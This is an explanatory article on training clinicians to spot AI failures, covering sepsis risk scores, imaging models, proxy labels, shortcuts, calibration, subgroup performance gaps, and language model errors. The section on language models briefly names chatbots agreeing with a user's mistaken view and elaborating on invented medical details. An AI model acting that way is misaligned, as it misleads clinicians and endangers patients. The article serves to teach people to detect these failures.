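# Teaching Clinicians to Recognize Machine Learning Failures

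## What does it mean to teach clinicians to recognize AI failures?

Teaching clinicians to recognize machine learning failures is a young branch of medical and nursing education. It is for doctors, nurses and students who work with software that estimates a patient's risk, marks a suspicious spot on a scan, answers a clinical question or drafts a note. Such software is sometimes wrong, and hospitals generally rely on the person reading the output to notice. Doctors and nurses may lack the skill to do this, and a course may not be able to teach it. Courses also differ in what they try to change in the learner, so a course can achieve its aim without making learners better at spotting errors.

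### What a trained model is

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. For example, a drug-allergy alert shows a warning if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin. To train a machine learning model, developers collect many past examples and run a fitting procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers are as close as possible to the ones recorded in those examples.

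One example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its inputs are facts about each patient, such as temperature, heart rate, age and white cell count. The label is the recorded answer for each past patient, either sepsis or no sepsis. The training data might be the inputs and labels from a hundred thousand old admissions. For a new patient, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1. The hospital chooses a threshold, and an alert appears on the nurse's screen when the number is above it.

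Developers can usually label the training data in more than one way. For sepsis, they might use the billing code, ask two doctors to review each chart, or look for the moment when someone ordered blood cultures and antibiotics together. These methods identify slightly different patients, and a model trained on billing codes becomes good at predicting billing codes. A nurse who sees a score of 0.72 on the screen can't tell how the patients were labeled or which hospitals and years the data came from.

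### The tools clinicians meet

Risk scores like this one appear in the electronic health record. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, defines predictive AI as any use of statistics or machine learning to classify people or give them a risk score. By its count, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Common uses are predicting which patients will return to hospital after discharge and catching disease early.

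Image readers mark or classify what is in an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram. They dominate the formal market. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorized AI medical devices included 1,039 imaging tools, nearly 80% of the total, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text to predict how a passage continues. The "label" is the next piece of text, and the finished model writes by making that prediction repeatedly. These models are a form of generative AI because they produce new content. An ambient scribe uses the same technology to document a visit. It records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it, and drafts the note for the clinician to correct and sign. Of 2,174 US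 acute care hospitals in a survey that the urgent care journal JUCM summarized, 31.5% had some generative AI built into the health record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year.

### Wrong outputs from a working model

Three measures describe how often a yes-or-no tool is right. Suppose the sepsis model runs on 1,000 general-ward patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The counts are made up, but the proportions are plausible.

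| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%).

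Developers tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity. Nurses on the ward have to deal with the model's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same model is used in an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Two in three alerts are now correct, even though the software hasn't changed.

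On the general ward, then, seven alerts in ten are false even when the model performs exactly as its developers measured it. "Recognizing AI failures" is therefore an ambiguous phrase. It can mean recognizing a wrong output, which is one bad answer about one patient, or a failure mode, which is a recurring way in which a model goes wrong, with a cause that someone could identify. Many of the 95 false alerts will have no cause beyond where the threshold is set, and lowering it to catch some of the ten missed patients would produce more false alerts. A clinician has to cope with these ordinary errors and, ideally, also notice when something has broken.

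Chatbots and AI scribes don't fit such a table well because they don't produce a single alert to accept or dismiss. A visit note may contain forty statements, one of them false, and also omit one that should be there.

### How many clinicians use AI

Surveys are the only evidence of how many clinicians use AI, and several have weak samples, but those that have asked the same question in successive years show fast growth. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the item on their own practice, 72% used at least one AI application, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common uses were summarizing research and standards of care (39%) and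 documenting visits, charts or billing codes (28%), while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

Fewer nurses than doctors use AI for work, 41% compared with 57% in Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* gives the sample as 692 nurses and 2,065 doctors from 118 countries. The gap may be closing in the United States. The *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), from the hiring company Incredible Health, surveyed 2,240 American nurses and found that 44% now use AI, up from 15% in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*. Far more of them used general chatbots than healthcare-specific tools. The most common uses were documentation and patient education, at 37% each, with clinical decision support at 13%.

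RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that in a poll of more than 2,100 general practitioners in Britain, 13% used AI tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves, and 4% did both. The 11% who found their own tools may be using software that no employer has checked.

Students have also started using generative AI without waiting for permission. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that 52.6% of 388 respondents at one French university had used it while on placement with patients, including 53.9% of nursing students and 47.8% of medical students. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Brennan, 2026) found that 88.7% of 177 US medical students surveyed in late 2024 had used ChatGPT. Of those users, 42.7% had asked it for differential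 diagnoses, the lists of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, and 21% had used it to help write clinical notes. More than half of the students who used it for notes were in their first or second year. Response rates were very low, at 8.5% in France and perhaps 2.3% in the United States. Keen users are probably more likely to answer a survey about AI, so the true shares could well be lower.

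### When the teaching can happen

Medical or nursing school is the earliest opportunity for this training. Students there have time for fundamentals, but they have seen few patients, and the tools they will use at work may not exist yet. Doctors then spend several years in residency, treating real patients under supervision with whatever software the hospital has bought. *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025) quotes Kimberly Lomis of the American Medical Association, who said that many residents can operate particular applications but "haven't had the fundamentals." Bruce Levy, who directs a clinical informatics fellowship at Geisinger College of Health Sciences, asked whether trainees should show that they can write a note before a tool writes notes for them. A doctor who has never written one may have little to judge the tool's draft against.

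Continuing education, usually in short courses, reaches clinicians who qualified before these AI tools existed. The last opportunity to teach them comes when a hospital installs a tool. Unlike a school course, training at that point can cover the specific score and threshold the clinicians will use, and the patients for whom the tool performs badly. Nurses have no equivalent of a doctor's years-long residency, so they depend more on their employers for this training. Employers often provide little. One in five US nurses surveyed by Incredible Health said AI tools appear with no explanation, and only 8% said their employer had communicated a clear AI plan for their role.

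Some bodies try to connect these stages. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, for example, is meant to cover a whole medical career. In practice, training is uneven. When the AMA asked doctors about training from any source, including school, residency, courses and employers, 27% had received none, and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot." Employers were the most common source. In the survey behind Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), 95% of British general practitioners reported no formal training. Most American doctors (92%) want more training, so lack of demand is not the obstacle, at least among them.

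### Four things a course may claim to teach

A course on recognizing AI failures might teach knowledge of the concepts, so that learners can say what a label is or why positive predictive value falls when a disease is rare. It might teach wariness, a lasting awareness that an output could be wrong. It might teach detection, which means picking out the wrong output in a particular case while accepting the right ones. Or it might teach reporting, which means realizing that a system is failing repeatedly and telling someone who can fix it or switch it off. Course descriptions can easily blur these aims, and an exam or questionnaire at the end usually measures only knowledge and wariness.

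In an invented case, a second-year resident has attended a good lecture on language models and can explain fabrication, in which a model presents false statements as fact. The resident distrusts the clinic's ambient scribe and warns the medical students about it. A 71-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat then mentions that three weeks ago, after a nosebleed, he stopped taking apixaban, a blood thinner prescribed to prevent stroke. The scribe's draft lists him as continuing apixaban twice daily. Six patients later, the resident reads the whole draft, trims a clumsy paragraph, and signs the note without correcting the error.

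The resident knew the concept and had the attitude. The resident also need not have been careless or unusually prone to automation bias (the tendency to accept automated advice without giving enough weight to contrary evidence). The false sentence was fluent and medically ordinary, and it matched the medication list in the record. Only comparing it with what the patient had said would have exposed the error, and a reader who is suspicious in general still doesn't know which of forty sentences to compare. The resident lacked something narrower, perhaps a habit of checking every drug in a draft against memory or the transcript before signing.

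More suspicion might have caught this error, but it would also have meant rewriting many correct notes from scratch. The sepsis table shows the same problem. A nurse who distrusts the model enough to ignore all 135 alerts correctly rejects 95 false ones but also ignores 40 patients with sepsis. This nurse is as wary as possible but shows no discrimination, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, as distinct from a readiness to reject outputs in general.

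Surveys of students suggest, but cannot prove, that these qualities don't always occur together. In *AI Use, Perceptions, and Perceived Impact Among Nursing Students* (Taka, Hasalla and colleagues, 2026), students at an Albanian university agreed more with a statement of concern about AI's reliability than with any other statement about AI. Yet 44.9% of the AI users among them used it every day, so doubt and daily use evidently coexist. In Brennan's sample, students who rated their understanding of AI as moderate or better had about twice the odds of cross-checking ChatGPT's answers more than half the time (odds ratio 2.31, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.97). This is mildly encouraging for courses that teach concepts, but the students were rating themselves, and a person can check often without catching many errors.

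*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) describes more direct evidence from a randomized trial with 111 first- and second-year medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and their confidence did not reliably separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Students like these cannot rely on a feeling of doubt to decide which outputs to check.

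Reporting is different again because a single clinician sees so few cases. If the resident had caught the apixaban error, they would naturally have fixed the sentence and called in the next patient, and the scribe would have kept making the same mistake in other rooms. Declines in a risk score's accuracy are also hard for one person to notice. If the sepsis model's alerts went from 30% correct to 20%, a nurse who handles ten alerts in a shift would expect two correct alerts instead of three, a difference nobody could tell from chance. Someone has to pool the cases, but ASTP found that while most hospitals evaluate predictive models for accuracy and bias, fewer do so for all or most of their models. Clinicians also need somewhere to report problems, and doctors in the AMA survey ranked a designated channel for this among their top requirements for adopting AI. But ASTP also found that in three-quarters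 of hospitals, several entities share responsibility for evaluating predictive AI, so a nurse who suspects a problem may not know who is responsible for it.

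## Which failures of prediction and imaging models should clinicians know?

Five failure modes recur in published tests of risk scores and imaging models: distribution shift, proxy labels, shortcuts, poor calibration, and weaker performance in some groups of patients. They overlap, and one tool can have several at once. In every case the software keeps running without an error message, and a faulty score looks just like a sound one.

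Researchers usually evaluate these models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a model that ranks patients well can still send alerts that are mostly false or display risks that are far too high.

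### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Training sets the weight of each input to fit one set of patients, examined by particular staff with particular machines. Suppose a sepsis model trained on general wards treats a heart rate of 110 as a strong warning sign. A hospital then uses it on a surgical ward, where pain and blood loss raise many patients' heart rates. The model still gives heart rate the same weight, so scores rise and nurses get alerts about patients who have no infection.

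The best-known case is a sepsis score from Epic Systems, a company whose record software ran in more than half of US hospitals and health systems by 2021. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the score. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63.

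The model performed worse than that figure suggests. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 843 alerts, about 12%, were correct. Most of those 843 patients had already received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have helped only the 183 who had not.

Shift explains only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed it to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset by when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

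Variation between hospitals that run the same software is a clearer sign of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

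In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. A clinician who learned in 2021 that the model doesn't work is therefore out of date, unless their hospital still uses the first version, as more than 100 organizations did in August 2025.

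The new version's performance still varies by site. It did worst at the two large academic referral centers, probably because more of their patients develop sepsis late in a stay, when it is harder to predict. Its scores are also unreliable in the first hour of care unless a complete blood count has come back, which a clinician can check at the bedside. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during this period of unreliable scores.

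Equipment can cause a shift even when the patients stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Assaad and colleagues with 100 microscope slides of thyroid cells. The model's AUROC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone images of the same slides, so only the camera differed. Varying the colors in the training images raised the smartphone AUROC to 0.960. The sample is small and the margins of error overlap.

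Some older models failed far more dramatically. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested a lung-sound classifier on recordings from a different stethoscope. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on the original data to 2.1%. That is much worse than guessing among its four categories, so the two sets of recordings probably differed in more than sound quality. A skin model in the same study labeled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Its only possible outputs were seven kinds of lesion, with no option for "no lesion." The team also tested add-on software that flags unfamiliar inputs, and it was over 95% accurate in most cases, so clinicians need not catch all such inputs themselves.

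Shift also happens over time, such as when a laboratory changes its test supplier or doctors start ordering cultures earlier. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Jeong, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024) reports a participant's remark at a research meeting that collecting more patients does not solve the problem when a new medication arrives. An alert can also change the data that researchers use to judge it. If it prompts doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and the hospital counts sepsis by those orders, the model will look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, though sepsis rates at their sites stayed in line with earlier years.

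A model's performance does not always decline quickly. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tracked the second version of Epic's sepsis model week by week at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and found no drift. However, they tracked it for less than six months, and the model was new.

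### When the disease becomes rarer

One kind of shift needs no fault in the model at all. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the patients whom the model scores:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The invented sepsis model from earlier had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In an intensive care unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, 67% of its alerts were correct. Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 2% have sepsis, it would flag 16 of the 20 with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it, so 14% of its 114 alerts would be correct.

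Nurses may generalize from their own experience with the model. One who moves between the intensive care unit and the clinic might conclude that it had broken, while one who stays in the intensive care unit might reasonably come to trust it and tell a colleague in the clinic to do the same.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but in practice they vary between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the alert at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the encounters they analyzed involved sepsis, and 20% of alerts were correct. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, at 4.1%, but only 13% of alerts were correct because specificity was 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth. Students should learn the formula, but it can't replace measuring an alert's accuracy at their own hospital.

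### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what clinicians care about. The model can predict the proxy accurately and still mislead its users, because they read the output as a prediction of what they care about.

The standard example is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer extra nursing attention and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The developer trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year. Insurers already record costs, which tend to rise with illness. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include barriers to reaching care and discrimination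 within it. The model learned this difference correctly, so it gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient, although race was not one of its inputs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score. In a simulation where the score treated equally sick patients alike, their share rose to 46.5%.

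*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test because it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The study also provides rare evidence on whether doctors notice such a fault. Patients who scored above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and considered whether to enroll them in the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random at each score level would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. Although the doctors had met these patients, they corrected only a small part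 of the bias. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the result is not a clean measure of the doctors' skill. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment.

When the researchers and the developer changed the model's label from cost to an index that combined cost and health, the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84% in the developer's national data. Newer methods can test a label before anyone builds the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) needed records from only 1,024 patients to show that a cost label grouped dissimilar Black and White patients together as high-risk, and that a count of chronic conditions did not.

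Some models still use cost as the label they predict. According to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, the formula that adjusts payments to private Medicare plans predicts each person's spending from historical data. Predicting spending makes more sense for setting payments than for measuring illness, but the predictions still reflect past gaps in access to care.

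Sepsis models have proxy labels too, because no single test settles who has sepsis. Dutta and colleagues graded the same scores from 198,494 encounters against three official definitions. Under the first, written for clinical use and research, there were 5,832 cases and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the second, for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85. Under the third, for hospital quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. The second Epic version trains on the first definition, which counts an infection only if staff took cultures and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognized are therefore labeled as not having it, and the model learns to give low scores to similar patients, for whom a warning would be most useful.

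### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how a model learns one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the films were positive for pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. The films differed slightly between the two hospitals, and a separate model could identify the source of more than 99.9% of them. Both signs of pneumonia in the lungs and anything that identified the hospital therefore predicted the label. Ranking the films by hospital alone produced an AUROC of 0.861.

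The pneumonia model trained on the pooled films scored 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The pooled score was higher than either because telling the hospitals apart raised it. On films from Indiana University, where that ability was useless, the model scored 0.815. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so that score is imprecise.

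To test the explanation, the team built training sets with equal numbers of patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was the same at both, the model did about as well on films from Indiana as on films from the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on films from the training hospitals but not on films from Indiana.

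A model can rely on something as plain as the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, which was among the features that Zech and colleagues found a model using to identify the hospital. Similar cases appeared during the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) concluded that models reported to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of disease. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* mentions arrows on the image as an example of what had worried skeptics. This can happen when a developer takes the COVID-19 films from one collection and the normal films from another, because any consistent difference in how the films are marked then predicts the diagnosis.

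Risk scores have a similar problem. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The second version seems much less dependent on such cues. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In Dutta and colleagues' data, however, removing scores from after the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a different measure of accuracy improved.

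Imaging models may also have become more reliable on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026), a chest X-ray model's AUROC on an outside dataset was only about two points below that of a version trained on that dataset. This is one experiment with one pair of datasets, and testing on outside data is still far from routine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reports that fewer than half of studies of AI for sepsis in intensive care reported such a test.

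### Poor calibration

A model is well calibrated when its stated risks match how often the disease occurs. Of the patients it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. Calibration is separate from ranking, which the AUROC measures. If someone halved every risk from a well-calibrated model, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but every stated risk would be half what it should be.

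Calibration often fails when a model is used where the disease is more or less common than in its training data. Its predictions start from the rate in that data and move up or down with each patient's signs. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) describes a model for adults in primary care that researchers also tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis. The model ranked these patients well by risk (AUROC 0.84), but 1.5 times as many had sepsis as it predicted. A predicted risk of 20% at that hospital therefore meant, on average, an actual risk nearer 30%.

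The calibration of Zech and colleagues' X-ray models was off by much more. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means that predictions are too spread out, and a higher slope means that they are too bunched together. The slope was 0.047 for a model trained on Mount Sinai X-rays and tested on NIH X-rays, and 10.4 for a model trained on NIH X-rays and tested on Mount Sinai X-rays.

Clinicians can also misread current sepsis scores as percentages because they run from 0 to 100. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The cutoff that best balanced missed cases against false alerts there was 9, and 11.4% of the patients who reached it had sepsis. The scale also differs between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases would have required alerting at a score of 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth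 and 37 at Emory. A patient who scores 25 would then trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, so a nurse who moves between these hospitals has to relearn what a score means.

### Weaker performance in some groups

A model can perform well on average but badly for a particular group of patients. Developers may have had few examples from that group, its labels may be wrong more often, or instruments may measure its patients less accurately. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen. Its accuracy varies with skin characteristics, and any model that uses its readings inherits the error.

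A model can also perform worse in a group that isn't defined by demographics. Dutta and colleagues found an overall AUROC of 0.89 for the second Epic sepsis model, but about two-thirds of their encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. Telling people who are well enough to go home from people who are seriously ill is fairly easy, and this raises the overall AUROC, much as recognizing the hospital raised the pooled X-ray figure. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC also varied by setting, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The same score therefore deserves less weight from an intensive care nurse than from an emergency nurse.

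Performance gaps by race and income are well documented in chest X-ray models. Gulamali and colleagues describe a standard model that misses disease more often in patients who are Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. When they used their method to choose which patients' X-rays to add to the training data, the gaps in AUROC shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For Black patients on Medicaid, two-thirds of the gap in missed diagnoses remained.

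Leaving race out of a model's inputs does not prevent racial bias, as the cost-based score showed. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a scheduling model that used employment, zip code, insurance and past missed appointments, and left Black patients waiting 33% longer than others.

Clinicians would also make mistakes if they assumed that every model is worse for Black patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues audited the second Epic sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major gap beyond that. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.92) than for White patients (0.88). Somebody has to test each tool to find out whether it has a gap, and in which direction.

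### What a clinician can see

The table shows where the failure mode itself becomes visible. But a clinician can sometimes catch a single wrong output without knowing why it is wrong, for instance by seeing clear lungs on an X-ray where the model reported pneumonia.

| Failure | In a single patient? | Across many patients? | What the hospital or vendor would need to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
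| Shift in patients | Sometimes, if the patient is clearly unlike those the tool is meant for | Yes, as a run of false alerts or missed cases | Local accuracy, and who was in the training data |
| Shift in equipment or practice | Sometimes, if an input is missing or comes from an unusual device | Yes, if errors begin after a known change | Accuracy by device, before and after the change |
| Shift over time | No | Only in large numbers | Accuracy month by month |
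| Proxy label | No | Rarely, and only by comparing scores with an independent measure of illness | What the model predicts, and how that differs from what clinicians want to know |
| Shortcut | Rarely, though a highlighted marker or arrow is a clue | Rarely, within one hospital | Accuracy on data from other hospitals |
| Poor calibration | No | Yes, if someone counts outcomes at each score | Predicted and observed rates, side by side |
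| Weaker performance in a group | No | Only if someone sorts the results by group | Accuracy for each group and each setting |

Most entries in the single-patient column are "no" or "rarely," so students who are taught these five failures and then told to watch for them at the bedside will mostly be unable to detect them. For example, a clinician who studied one patient, however closely, could not have discovered that a score predicted cost.

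For a single patient, a clinician can usefully check whether the inputs are complete and correct, whether the patient belongs to the population the tool is for, and whether the image came from the usual kind of machine. These checks are narrow and specific enough to practice, and they differ from tool to tool. For example, checking whether the blood count has come back is useful with the second Epic sepsis model but not with a mammogram reader.

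For the other failures, clinicians need facts that somebody else holds, so they should learn which facts to ask for: what exactly the model predicts, where and when its training data were collected, which version is running, what share of its alerts are correct on this ward at this threshold, and for which patients it does worse. A school can use the historical cases to teach why each question matters, but only the hospital can supply the answers, and it has to supply them again when the vendor updates the model. Doctors need these details because knowing only that algorithms can be biased is not enough to decide which scores to adjust, or in which direction. If they know that a score predicts cost, for example, they can allow for that when a patient has had little access to care.

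Clinicians also notice patterns that the hospital should record but may not have yet, such as a string of odd scores in the week after the laboratory changed a test. If they report the tool, the date and what had recently changed, someone with access to all the scores can find out whether the pattern was due to chance.

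## Which failures of language models and AI scribes should clinicians know?

Clinicians who use language models need to know four failures: the model may fabricate facts and citations, elaborate on a false detail in the prompt, agree with the user's mistaken view, or wrongly omit or insert information when drafting notes. Unlike a proxy label or poor calibration, these failures are usually visible in a single output if the reader knows which sentence to check and what to check it against.

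### Why the errors look different

A language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas a sepsis score is always the same for the same inputs. The model builds its answer by picking each piece of text from the likely candidates, usually with some element of chance. Rewording the question can also change the medical content of the answer. A clinician who reports a bad answer should include the exact prompt and the model version, because a colleague who phrases the question differently may never see the error.

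This process favors likely text, so a false sentence has the same grammar and confident tone as a true one. The model often gives reasons for the false sentence too. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* warns that a clinician who reads a model's step-by-step reasoning cannot tell whether it describes how the model reached its answer or is a justification produced afterwards. Clinicians can still use the reasons as a list of claims to check, but the reasons' consistency with each other is weak evidence that the answer is right.

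Where clinicians need to look to catch a fabrication depends on the task. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* distinguishes fabrications that contradict the material given to the model from those that this material can neither confirm nor refute. If a model summarizes a discharge letter, the clinician can find contradictions by comparing the summary with the letter. If it answers a question about a drug from what it learned in training, the clinician has to check the answer against another source.

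### Fabricated facts and citations

*Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives several causes of fabrication. The training text contains errors, and many models do not check their output against any record of facts. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Kalai and Vempala that even a well-calibrated model will fabricate. This happens with citations, for example, because a journal article's identification number follows no rule that a model could learn. Unless the model has effectively memorized the number, it can at best produce one that looks right.

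Early versions of ChatGPT invented article titles and PubMed numbers to support their answers. Other invented citations are harder to spot because, as *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* notes, models can assemble them from parts of real ones. Suppose a resident asks how to dose an antibiotic for a patient on dialysis and gets a dose with a reference. The journal is real and the named author does write about dialysis, but the article does not exist. A quick search for the author would wrongly reassure the resident.

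Clinicians can check a model's claim by opening the cited source and finding the passage that supports it. Harvard Macy Institute's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors* describes a course in which medical trainees list the model's claims in a table, with the source for each, the type of source, and a judgment of whether it supports the claim. That judgment matters more as models gain search tools. A model that searches the web is more likely to cite a real article, but the article may be about a different dose or different patients. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* found that search reduced fabrication in earlier models but did not eliminate it.

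### Elaboration of a false detail

Sometimes the user introduces the false statement, for example by describing a case with an abnormal result from a test that does not exist. A language model continues the text it receives, so it is likely to interpret the result. Its training data probably contained few case descriptions followed by a remark that the test does not exist.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They wrote 300 short, physician-validated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and Helkand Disease, which one answer described as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and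 diarrhea." The team counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

Across six models and 5,400 outputs, error rates ranged from 50% to 82%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, and a distilled (compressed) version of DeepSeek had the highest, according to Medical Economics (2025). Adding a short warning to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Making the models always pick the most likely text made no significant difference, which suggests that random word choice was not the main cause of the errors.

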